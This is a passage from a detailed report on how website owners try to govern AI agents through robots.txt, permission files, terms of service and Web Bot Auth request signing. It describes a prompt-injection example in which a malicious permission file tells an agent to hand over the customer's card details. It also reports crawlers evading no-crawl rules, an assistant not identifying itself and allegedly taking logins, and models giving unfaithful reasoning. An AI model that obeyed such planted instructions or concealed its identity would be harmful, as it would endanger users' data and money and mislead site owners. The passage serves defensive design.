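OpenAI distinguishes its crawlers from the page visits ChatGPT makes for users. An owner can disallow GPTBot to keep her pages out of training, or OAI-SearchBot to keep them out of ChatGPT's search answers. In its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI says its crawlers stop immediately when robots.txt disallows them. But its documentation makes an exception for ChatGPT-User, the name it uses when a user's question leads ChatGPT to visit a page: "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply."

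OpenAI's exception for ChatGPT-User is a change of position. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's earlier documentation listed robots.txt settings for all three bots, while the revised version lists them only for the two crawlers and not for ChatGPT-User. PPC Land concludes that ChatGPT-User will ignore the file. OpenAI says only that the rules "may not apply", so an owner cannot tell when the bot will obey her refusal.

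Google makes a similar distinction. It says its common crawlers, such as Googlebot, "always respect" robots.txt when they crawl automatically, but its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch. These fetchers include Google-Agent, the name used by agents on Google's servers that browse the web and perform actions for users. Perplexity takes the same view of its fetcher, Perplexity-User, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

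Anthropic says that its bots, including Claude-User, honour robots.txt, and that disallowing Claude-User "prevents our system from retrieving your content in response to a user query". It warns that doing so may make the site less visible to Claude's users. This commitment covers only three bots, which collect or retrieve pages. Anthropic deals separately with Claude-Agent, the name for browsers it hosts so that Claude can complete tasks for users, so a rule for Claude-User may not stop Claude from placing an order.

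The main argument for ignoring robots.txt is that browsers do so too. When somebody types an address into Chrome, it loads the page whatever the file contains. Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent the web's new visitor just got an identity* sets out this argument, treating Google-Agent as another way for a person to open a page. Accessibility strengthens the argument. Google's list also includes Read Aloud, which turns a page into speech when a user asks. An owner who disallows all bots to deter scrapers probably does not want to stop somebody with poor sight from hearing the page.

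The analogy fits less well when the agent chooses the pages. The florist asked which power supply would fit and never named the manufacturer's site. An agent might open thirty pages to answer her, following links as a crawler does, and she might read none of them. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) take the user's side, arguing that agents acting for people should have the same access as those people. They propose that sites limit how fast agents make requests instead of shutting them out.

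Some of Google's other fetchers also have the site owner's agreement to visit, so robots.txt hardly matters for them. Site Verifier fetches a code that the owner has put on the site to prove ownership, and Publisher Center fetches feeds that publishers have supplied. Google-Agent lacks this justification because it acts for a user whom the owner may never have dealt with.

Much of the disagreement would disappear if companies distinguished general refusals from those that name a specific agent. A rule for all bots (`User-agent: *`) may predate AI agents, and its author may have had only search engines in mind. But an owner who disallows ChatGPT-User by name almost certainly meant to refuse the fetches that ChatGPT makes for its users. The browser analogy may be a reason not to give her a veto, but it doesn't make her refusal any less clear.

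Robots.txt largely doesn't cover agents that work inside the user's own browser. A crawler follows the group of rules listed under its name, and an agent that sends the same user-agent string as Chrome gives site owners no name to list.

### Which bots comply

*Anumati* reports that the 2025 AI Agent Index found explicit statements that crawlers respect robots.txt for only 6 of 30 agents, and no clear statement for 16. Like the index's other findings, these figures are based on companies' own documents. For example, the "web conduct" entry on the index's *Claude Code* page repeats Anthropic's description of its bots.

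Search Engine Journal summarises figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access. On the European sites TollBit discussed, about 15 per cent of identified AI page-fetchers reached addresses that the owners had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed them by name. ChatGPT-User did so on the largest number of sites.

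TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's stated policy. The figure for ChatGPT-User therefore includes requests that fall under an exception OpenAI has announced. It does not show that OpenAI broke a promise, although the bot still requested addresses that owners had disallowed. The figures also leave out agents that pass for ordinary browsers, because they cover only bots that TollBit could identify.

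More sites disallow ChatGPT-User, the best-known page-fetcher, than any other. In Europe, only 9 per cent of the sites disallowed Claude-User and 13 per cent disallowed Perplexity-User, compared with 26 per cent for each in North America. European owners refuse Claude-User less often than ChatGPT-User, although Anthropic has promised to obey their refusals and OpenAI has not.

An experiment in which researchers control robots.txt can show more than traffic counts can. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues published different versions of the file on their own institution's websites and studied 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some kinds of bots, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all, and a bot that hasn't read the file avoids disallowed pages only by chance.

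According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, customers who had refused Perplexity in both robots.txt and firewall rules complained that it still obtained their content. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects websites, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributes differences in compliance with robots.txt to incentives. Search engines have followed the file consistently because both they and the sites benefit. A scraper that wants as much data as possible gains nothing by complying. Agents fall in between, since a shop may welcome their orders while a newspaper loses advertising income when a reader sends an agent instead of visiting.

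### Robots.txt in court

US courts have mostly treated robots.txt as a request. The clearest ruling came in December 2025, in the publisher Ziff Davis's copyright case against OpenAI. US copyright law forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a protected work, and Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in New York dismissed the claim, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn.

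*Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), an earlier case with unusual facts, went a little further. A law firm had viewed old copies of an opponent's web pages in the Internet Archive. The Archive normally withheld its copies of a site if the owner had refused it access in robots.txt, but a server fault let some through. A federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted that robots.txt was a technological measure in that situation, because the Archive's software normally enforced it. The law firm still won, because it had only requested the pages and received them. Without software like the Archive's to enforce it, robots.txt does not block a bot that never reads it.

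A robots.txt file can still count as notice. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, a trespass case about automated queries, the judge observed that eBay expressly told automated visitors they were not welcome. He did not have to decide whether robots.txt alone would have been enough, because eBay had also objected to Bidder's Edge directly and blocked its IP addresses.

Courts have disagreed about what to infer when an owner does not use these signals. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer knew that a short instruction on his pages would stop Google from offering stored copies of them, but he left it out. The court held that he had impliedly licensed the copies. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a judge in New York refused to infer a licence from a publisher's failure to exclude a crawler through robots.txt, because she did not think owners should have to opt out to keep their rights. Under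 RFC 9309, a crawler may proceed if the file is missing, but its absence is weak evidence that the owner has agreed to anything in particular.

None of these rulings depended on an agent fetching a page that a user had just asked for. Under the CFAA, an owner relying on robots.txt would face two uncertainties. *Van Buren* left open whether a written rule is enough to make access unauthorised, and *hiQ* raised doubt about whether access to public pages can be unauthorised at all. In Britain, a refusal that names the agent would help to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, but only if the defendant had read the refusal or run software that read it.

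European copyright law gives such files a firmer role in controlling text and data mining. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders reserve their works from commercial mining, and for online material it refers to machine-readable ways of doing so. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to following RFC 9309 when they crawl for training data. These rules concern copying, so they would not help a shop that objects to an agent placing an order.

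### Preferences about AI training

The IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF), which began in 2025, has been working on a way for owners to object to some uses of a page without blocking crawlers. In drafts from that year, the group proposed a "Content-Usage" line for robots.txt and a matching label that a server could send with each page. An owner could write "train-ai=n" to ask that nobody train a model on her product pages, while still letting a search engine index them.

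The group's work was still in draft in late 2026, but Anthropic began recognising a no-training signal based on it on 30 October 2026. Anthropic says its reading of the signal may change as the standard develops. It gives priority to rules that name ClaudeBot, its training crawler, so an owner who adds a general request not to train should remove any older line that allows ClaudeBot.

AIPREF does not help owners control what agents do on a site. For example, an agent that orders a power supply from the site without training a model complies fully with a no-training preference.

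### Rules for clicks and forms

Marro and colleagues propose a separate file for actions, called agent-permissions.json. The owner puts it in a site's ".well-known" folder, a conventional place for files that software looks for, or links to it from a particular page. Its main fields, as they stand in the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *agent-permissions.json*, the project's specification, are these:

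| Field | What the owner states |
|---|---|
| metadata | The version of the format, when she last updated the file and, if she likes, her name |
| strict | Whether agents may do things that no rule mentions |
| resource_rules | An action, the part of the page concerned, whether agents may perform it, and any limits |
| action_guidelines | Instructions in ordinary language, marked MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD or SHOULD NOT |
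| api | Programming interfaces that agents can use instead of the page |

The actions include reading text, following links, clicking, filling in a field, submitting a form and uploading a file. The limits can restrict how often an agent acts or at what hours, or require a person to confirm. With these, the shop can write the rule that robots.txt could not express:

```
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
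    "last_updated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
  },
  "strict": false,
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#buy", "allowed": false },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#returns", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ]
}
```

An agent may read everything in this shop but may not click the element labelled "buy" in the page's code. It may submit the returns form once a person has confirmed. To accept orders that customers approve, the owner can later change the second rule to "true" and require the same confirmation.

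Marro and colleagues intend the code between the agent and the browser to enforce these rules. That code checks the file before each click and blocks the click if a rule forbids it, even if the model has issued a command to buy. The guidelines in ordinary language can restrict actions that no single button represents, such as sending unsolicited messages to other customers, but the model receives them as text and may not follow them.

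The click rules are also fragile because they are precise. If a designer renames the "buy" button, the rule no longer matches it, and with "strict" set to false an agent is allowed to click it. The rule may never have covered a "buy again" button in the customer's order history if that button has a different name. Setting "strict" to true closes these gaps, but then the site owner has to list every harmless action as allowed. The rate limits apply to each running agent separately, so with a limit of ten orders an hour, a thousand agents can place ten thousand orders an hour without breaking the rules.

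The evidence for the format so far comes from two prototypes by Marro and colleagues. One is a software library that lets agents read and apply the file. The other is a tool that crawls a site and drafts the file from plain instructions such as "don't let agents register an account". The prototypes show that developers and owners could adopt the format with modest effort. However, Marro and colleagues give no figures for how often agents follow the guidelines or how accurately the tool finds the right buttons, and the working group still describes the specification as unfinished.

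They expect the file to work better for shops, booking services and public bodies, which gain when an agent completes a task, than for sites that rely on advertising. They also expect developers to support it so that sites have less reason to block their agents. That incentive depends on sites being able to recognise agents that follow the rules. A shop that can't tell them apart from other agents may block them all, which is one reason for the proposals to have agents sign their requests.

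Several other groups have proposed their own files. OpenTerms' *Machine-Readable Permissions for Web-Interacting Agents* promotes openterms.json, in which a site declares whether agents may read, scrape, call APIs, make purchases or train models. Agents that check the file keep a cryptographic receipt. Bandara and colleagues propose an agents.txt file with graduated permissions that account for an agent's purpose. Until developers settle on one format, an owner who publishes one of these files cannot assume that a visiting agent will look for it.

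### Fixed addresses and text on the page

An owner could also write "No AI agents" on the product page. An agent has less reason to trust that sentence than a rule in robots.txt, because a shop's page can also contain text from customers, sellers and advertisers. To send agents elsewhere, a rival seller could post a review stating that the shop prohibits automated purchases. A language model may have trouble telling this review from a notice by the owner.

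Usually only somebody who controls the server can put a file at /robots.txt or in the ".well-known" folder. A refusal there therefore probably comes from whoever runs the site, though a hosting company or contractor may have written it without asking the owner. A page can also link to its own version of agent-permissions.json, which is somewhat less secure because anyone who can alter the page's code can replace the owner's rules. Most sites stop users who post reviews from adding such code, but an agent still has more reason to trust the file at the fixed address.

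Some of a permission file's contents may be unsafe to obey, even if the file is at the expected address. Koster and colleagues tell programmers to treat even robots.txt as untrusted content. Marro and colleagues warn that a malicious site could use the guidelines in its permission file for prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes for instructions. For example, if the file said that agents must enter the customer's date of birth and card number before browsing, an agent that treated every line as a command would hand them over.

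Refusals are safer to follow than instructions of that kind. If an agent wrongly believes the shop has refused it, the florist loses a little time and buys her power supply somewhere else. If it wrongly believes the shop has told it to do something, it may disclose her data or spend her money. Developers can therefore let a permission file narrow what an agent does without letting it add to the agent's task. They can also enforce that limit in ordinary code, outside the model. The reason to do so is that "prompt instructions are not a security boundary," as Jernalczyk writes in *IntentWeb Agent Manifest*, a draft for another such file.

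## Setting conditions in terms of service

An owner can use a permission file to tell agents what she wants. If she puts the same conditions in her terms of service and a visitor agrees, they become a contract, and she can sue for breach even where computer-access law gives her no claim. The Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to bring such a claim when it ruled for Perplexity. How useful the claim is depends on whether the user, the developer or nobody has agreed to the terms.

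### Notice and assent

Under US law, terms bind visitors who had reasonable notice of them and did something that showed agreement, even if they never read the terms. Owners get the firmest agreement by requiring visitors to click to accept. For example, Amazon's *Buy with Prime Conditions of Use* (2025) takes effect when a merchant clicks a "Sign Up" button.

Terms that a site only links to are harder to enforce. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a customer sued after the bookseller cancelled his order. The site had a "Terms of Use" link at the bottom of every page, but the Ninth Circuit held that the link alone did not give him enough notice of the terms, so their arbitration clause did not bind him.

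A visitor who knows the terms can be bound by them, even if a program makes the visits. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried a database of domain-name owners every day to find sales leads. Because the terms arrived only with each answer, Verio argued that it had never agreed to them. The federal appeals court in New York compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price only on leaving. The argument might have worked for a single visit, but Verio returned daily and admitted knowing the terms.

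Account holders have usually agreed to a site's terms in advance. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), anyone who uses the company's services accepts the conditions, and account holders are responsible for everything that happens under their password. The terms can also change while an agent is working. On 14 August 2026, Amazon emailed its US customers new terms that required arbitration and barred class actions. *Amazon reinstates binding arbitration, bars class-action lawsuits* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the terms took effect immediately and that customers accepted them by continuing to use Amazon.

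If the florist had an agent reordering labels on Amazon, its next order could count as her acceptance of the new terms. She might object that she never saw the email announcing them because another agent had filed it away. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to new terms that his phone company had only posted on its website. An email is better notice than a website posting, and under the electronic-transactions law of most US states, she can receive a message without being aware of it. A court would still have to decide whether receipt was enough to change her contract.

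### When the agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose the florist's usual shop has sold out, so her agent opens an account for her at a second shop and ticks a box to accept its terms. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs ("electronic agents") to form a contract even if no person knew what they did or what terms resulted. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

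Section 14 prevents a party from objecting to a contract merely because no human reviewed it. Other law decides whether the click is attributed to the florist. *Anumati* reads the section more broadly, to mean that such contracts bind the human principal even if she is unaware of them.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. On this view, the florist's agent is not a legal agent, and its click counts as hers. A human assistant, by contrast, could bind her only within the authority she had given the assistant or had led the shop to believe the assistant had. Authority to buy a power supply would normally include accepting ordinary conditions of sale, but probably not agreeing to a two-year maintenance plan.

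Under both approaches, the florist and the shop have a contract for the power supply. The approaches differ on the maintenance plan. If a human assistant had exceeded instructions by accepting the plan, the florist could disown the acceptance. A tool has no authority to exceed, so treating the agent as a tool may leave her with less protection. UETA lets an individual undo some of her own mistakes when the other side's program gave her no chance to correct them. A mistake by her agent does not fit that rule easily, so she would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake.

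The agent's click does not ordinarily bind its developer, because the developer is neither buying nor selling anything. It could if the developer holds the account, as Amazon says Perplexity did with "Buy with Pro". Anyone who signs a company up for Amazon's Buy with Prime states that they have legal authority to bind it, but an employee's agent can click the sign-up button even when the employee has no such authority.

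### When the agent never sees the terms

An agent may go from the product page to payment without opening the terms if the shop takes orders without an account. If the florist had done the same, under *Nguyen* she would probably not be bound by terms that the shop had only linked to, though she would still have to pay.

Courts judge notice by what a reasonable person would see. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that tiny grey print gave too little notice. The size and colour of a link make no difference to an agent that reads the page's code, and an agent ordering through an API may receive no link at all. Existing cases do not settle whether a court should ask what the florist would have noticed or what her agent received. A log showing that the agent opened the terms would help the shop, because the developer could have programmed the agent to show her the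 terms.

If the florist already has an account with a shop, she accepted its terms when she signed up, so it matters much less that her agent didn't see them. If the terms forbid agents, she breaches them by sending one, whether or not the agent read them.

### When the developer has agreed to nothing

Customers usually cannot make promises for other people without those people's authority. Amazon writes its conditions to cover a customer's whole household, but in *B.F. v. Amazon* (2021) the Ninth Circuit refused to hold children to arbitration terms that their parents had accepted for Alexa devices. The florist's agreement with a shop does not bind her agent's developer just because the agent uses her account.

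The shop could argue that the developer accepted the terms by its own conduct. Kiwi.com, a travel company, sold Southwest Airlines tickets without the airline's permission and kept using Southwest's site after the airline had sent it letters about the site's terms. In *Southwest v. Kiwi.com* (2021), a federal judge in Texas found that Southwest was likely to win on breach of contract and ordered Kiwi to stop. This argument suits agents that run on the developer's servers, but it is harder to apply to Comet because the Ninth Circuit regarded the customer as the visitor.

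A New York judge reasoned differently in *Motise v. America Online* (2004). Motise had used his stepfather's account without seeing its terms, and the judge held that he could not benefit from the account without being bound by them. An agent's developer would reply that it gets no benefit from the account, since the florist receives the parcel. That reply is weaker if the developer also keeps her order history for its own purposes.

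An owner can also sue a developer for interfering with her customers' contracts. She must generally show that the developer knew of the contract and intentionally caused customers to break it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the game company Blizzard brought this claim against MDY, which sold Glider, a bot that played *World of Warcraft* for its users. The game's terms banned bots, so players who used Glider broke their contracts with Blizzard. The Ninth Circuit sent the claim back for trial because the parties disputed important facts.

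### Owners' clauses on agents

Some terms ban agents outright, while others admit them on conditions. The table compares five agreements.

| Agreement | Date of the version | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, for shoppers | 30 May 2025; the 14 August 2026 version keeps the agent clause | Agents may enter if they identify themselves, follow technical rules and have not received a request to stay away |
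| Amazon, for sellers | 4 March 2026 | Agents must identify themselves, follow a separate Agent Policy and stop on request |
| eBay | 20 February 2026 | No automated access without eBay's express permission |
| LinkedIn | 20 November 2024 | No bots or other unauthorised automated methods for gaining access, sending messages or posting |
| GitHub, a code-hosting site | 16 November 2020 | Bots may not register accounts, but a person may set up a "machine account", accept the terms for it and take responsibility for its actions |

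Amazon's shopper terms require an agent to put "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string of every request. The agent may not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, solve a CAPTCHA or get around a block, and it must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. An agent that follows these rules has no secure right to enter, because Amazon may limit any agent "at our sole discretion". ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* (2026), a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, classed the agent clause as unique among 352 platforms. The same service's *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026) shows that the clause remained after the August change to arbitration.

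eBay banned automated access well before it mentioned agents. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new clauses together. The old one already forbade robots, scrapers and "other automated means" without permission. The new one adds "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to order "without human review". PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* gives the date on which it took effect.

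An agent that waits for the florist to approve the order still needs eBay's permission, because it is still an automated means of access. The words about human review describe only one example of forbidden automation.

eBay does give that permission to some companies. According to EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*, the ban presumably leaves out ChatGPT, because eBay had agreed to try out OpenAI's Operator agent. CX Network reports that eBay also changed its robots.txt in December 2025, and that its rules for the shopping-cart pages made an exception for Google's shopping bot. eBay told the publication that its rules let it apply safeguards and usage limits. They also let eBay choose which AI companies its customers can shop through.

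### Amazon's refusal of Muse

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can complete purchases for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the service, and Meta declined. Bishop (2026) reported on 20 September, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, that Amazon had begun blocking the assistant.

People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a pop-up, quoted by Constantin, that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". The pop-up also stated that customers had agreed to those conditions. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) therefore describes the block as a restriction on Amazon's own customers.

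Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. It said Muse also appeared to capture and store customers' login details and scraped data from their accounts. Amazon also objected that shoppers who use agents miss the personalised parts of its pages. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food-delivery app, saying such an app should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

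When it launched Muse, Meta had said that the assistant could not see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and that Meta keeps login details in secure storage, where the AI can use them without seeing them. This answers part of Amazon's objection, but Meta's systems still hold the passwords even if the AI never sees them. Constantin found no response from Meta to the block.

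TechSpot reported that by 25 September Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. According to the article, Amazon also has a commercial motive, because it earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year and an agent that goes straight to a product may skip the sponsored results.

Amazon addressed its pop-up to customers, the people its contract most clearly binds, but they could do little to comply except stop using Muse, because only Meta can change the user-agent string that its servers send. Amazon's shopper terms apply to anyone who uses an agent or would "allow, enable, or cause" one to enter. That description fits a developer well, but the terms bind Meta only if it has agreed to them, and it may not have.

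Amazon's argument that Meta agreed to its terms would resemble Southwest's against Kiwi, since Meta's machines visit the store and Amazon has told Meta its conditions. Meta could reply that each visit is its customer's and that it openly refused Amazon's request. Owners have another reason for caution in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), in which Meta sued a company that collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The California judge read Meta's terms as governing use through an account, so they did not forbid collecting posts while logged out. That reading is less helpful to Meta against Amazon because Muse enters the store through accounts, although the accounts belong to its users.

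Meta is also more exposed under the CFAA than Perplexity was with Comet, because Muse's requests come from Meta's own machines. Even so, Amazon's pop-up cited its contract with customers. A claim that customers broke that contract avoids the question of who accessed the computer, but any breach would be the customers', so Amazon would need another theory, such as interference, to hold Meta liable.

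### Proving damage and avoiding copyright law

An owner who wins a contract case normally recovers the losses the breach caused. When the florist's agent buys a power supply, the shop gains a sale. To claim lost advertising income, the shop would have to show that the florist would otherwise have seen and clicked on sponsored products. The time engineers spend detecting agents may be easier to measure, but a court would ask how much of it one customer's agent caused. If the owner can't prove a loss, courts in some states award a token sum, and in others the claim may fail.

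An owner can ask for an injunction instead, as Southwest did, but the judges in Amazon's appeal thought Amazon's evidence of harm was too weak to justify one. After that ruling, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, advised retailers to name automated agents in their terms, obtain consent conspicuously, and keep records of disruption and of attempts to get around their blocks.

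Federal copyright law can also displace a contract claim that amounts to a complaint about copying, though courts disagree about when it does. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone database, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who accept it, whereas copyright binds everyone. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. A judge in California reached the same result in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), because X was trying to control the copying of posts that its users had written.

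The risk that copyright law displaces a claim under the terms matters more when agents read a site than when they buy from it. If the printer manufacturer's terms forbid agents to copy product descriptions, a claim under them looks much like a copyright claim. A shop that forbids agents to place orders is controlling its own dealings, and copyright gives it no equivalent right. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit likewise found that copyright law did not displace the claim about bots in the game.

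Copyright law is less of an obstacle for European owners. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a price-comparison site that took flight data from Ryanair after accepting its terms. The court held that if neither copyright nor the special database right protects a database, the EU's database directive does not stop the owner from restricting its use by contract.

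### Terms that nobody reads

Under contract law, terms can bind people who have not read them, and most people do not read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 per cent missed the clause. Ravi Kiran Kadaboina, who proposed *Anumati*, had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. Its median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

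A user may therefore breach a ban on agents that she has never noticed. Losing her account is probably a bigger worry than damages, since few owners would sue over an order for one power supply. Amazon can close accounts and cancel orders at its discretion, and a customer who loses her account may lose much more than the order. Amazon's August change to its terms also sends most disputes to private arbitration, so courts may seldom decide whether its agent clause binds an ordinary shopper.

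Business users can unknowingly breach new terms through a service they hired years earlier. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* told sellers that the company was adding rules for automated software and AI agents. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*, sellers accepted the new agreement by continuing to use Amazon's services. Some sellers who had read the notice could not tell whether they were complying. One asked on Amazon's forum whether GETIDA, a widely used service that claims reimbursements from Amazon, now counted as an agent. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* found no official reply, and another seller pointed out that Amazon's link to the policy led to the wrong page.

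### Recording adherence with Anumati

Software can read terms that people skip. *Anumati* would have an agent evaluate each clause of a policy and record how it applied the clause. Kadaboina designed it for one agent calling another, so the shop would need its own agent or a similar service to use it for the florist's order.

The shop first publishes a machine-readable policy, divided into permissions, prohibitions and obligations. Each version carries a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. For example, one clause might require the customer to confirm orders above $100, and another might forbid keeping her order history.

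The florist's agent then writes a consent record that states, for each clause, whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. The agent can accept the policy, reject it or accept it conditionally. If it disputes the clause on order history, the shop must block the functions governed by that clause but can still take the order. Each consent record points to the previous one, and a record can expire when the shop issues a new version of the policy. Because clauses keep their identifiers between versions, the agent can find what has changed without reviewing the whole policy again.

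Finally, before each action, the agent records which clause it considered, whether it decided to proceed, refuse or ask a person, and why. For an order of $140, it might cite the confirmation clause and ask the florist. *Anumati* calls this record proof of adherence, as opposed to the proof of acceptance that an ordinary click provides.

The consent record is good evidence of which version of the terms the agent accepted, which is often unclear with ordinary terms. A digital signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not when it was signed. The two parties could also work together to rewrite the whole chain. Kadaboina therefore allows them to store a hash of each record in an outside ledger.

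The agent writes its own adherence record, so the record does not prove compliance, although Kadaboina claims that it proves both agreement and compliance. The agent could record a decision to delete the florist's order history and then keep the history, and the shop would still receive a valid signed record. The reasoning written in the record may also not be what determined the action. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues rearranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models shifted towards "(A)" on new questions and justified their answers without mentioning the pattern.

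Kadaboina used a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a design, to verify nine properties of the system. One is that no call goes ahead without a consent record. These checks concern the order of steps, so they cannot show that an agent has understood a clause or reported its actions truthfully.

The shop can check the agent's record of an order against its own server logs. It most needs a similar check on what happens to data after the agent leaves, but it has none. The record can also be used as evidence against the florist. If her agent notes that the shop forbids agents and then buys the power supply anyway, the shop has written evidence of notice. A link at the bottom of a page would not have provided that evidence.

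## Identifying the agent and the person it acts for

An owner's terms or permission file can treat two agents differently only if the owner can tell them apart. Suppose the florist wants to accept orders from an agent that checks with the customer before paying, but not from one that stores customers' passwords. If both identify themselves as Chrome, the florist has to admit both or refuse both. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated software now sends more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network, and that agents are the fastest-growing part. A shop that refuses all automated traffic may therefore turn away more and more customers.

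As Cloudflare wrote in a blog post, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," so even a perfect test for telling programs from people would not solve the shop's problem. The shop needs to know which agent has arrived.

### Weak evidence from strings and addresses

The user-agent string is weak evidence because anyone can copy it, so a scraper can identify itself as Claude-User. An agent can also identify itself as Chrome, though not always to deceive. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on Chrome's engine may send Chrome's string so that pages display properly, even when its operator wants sites to recognise it.

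Internet addresses are harder to fake, because a website sends its answer to the address the request came from. An agent company can publish its addresses so that owners can check requests against them. But many agents run on rented cloud machines, and cloud providers share addresses between customers and reassign them. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that a list of approved addresses is out of date within a week. A company can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may carry a bad reputation from a previous holder. An agent in the florist's browser uses her home internet address, so the shop can't use the address to identify the agent.

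### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for how automated software signs its web requests. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare filed the first version in May 2025, and Sandor Major of Google joined him later. An IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026.

The agent's company first generates a key pair, two linked numbers called the private key and the public key. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but cannot make new ones. The company publishes the public key in a key directory, a file in the ".well-known" folder of a domain it controls. A site fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file comes from that domain.

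Suppose the florist's agent runs on the servers of a company that controls agentco.example. At 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 it submits her order to shop.example. The request contains these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Request line | `POST /checkout` | The agent is submitting something to the checkout |
| Host | `shop.example` | The site it is addressing |
| Content-Digest | A hash of the order form | Lets the shop detect any change to the order |
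| Signature-Agent | The HTTPS address of agentco.example, labelled `sig1` | Where the shop can find the public key |
| Signature-Input: covered parts | `"@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1"` | The signature covers the method (POST), the shop's domain, the path, the hash and the Signature-Agent entry |
| Signature-Input: `created` | `1796464800` | 10:00:00, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
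| Signature-Input: `expires` | `1796464860` | One minute later |
| Signature-Input: `keyid` | A 43-character code computed from the public key | Which key in the directory to use |
| Signature-Input: `nonce` | A random string | Lets the shop notice a second use |
| Signature-Input: `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | The purpose of the signature |
| Signature | A long string of characters | The result of signing all of this with the private key |

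This agent signs more than the draft requires. A signature needs to cover only the Signature-Agent entry and either the site's domain or the page's full address. The nonce is optional. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

When the request arrives, the shop's software checks the tag and the times. It then looks for the key in its stored copy of agentco.example's directory, fetching the directory if it has no copy. It rebuilds the signed text from the request and uses the public key to test the signature against that text. It also hashes the order form and compares the result with the Content-Digest field. If anybody has altered a covered part in transit, one of these tests will fail. Many sites leave this work to a network such as Cloudflare, which receives their requests and can store keys for all its customers.

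A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from agentco.example's directory signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission for what it is trying to do.

### Replays, stolen keys and unknown signers

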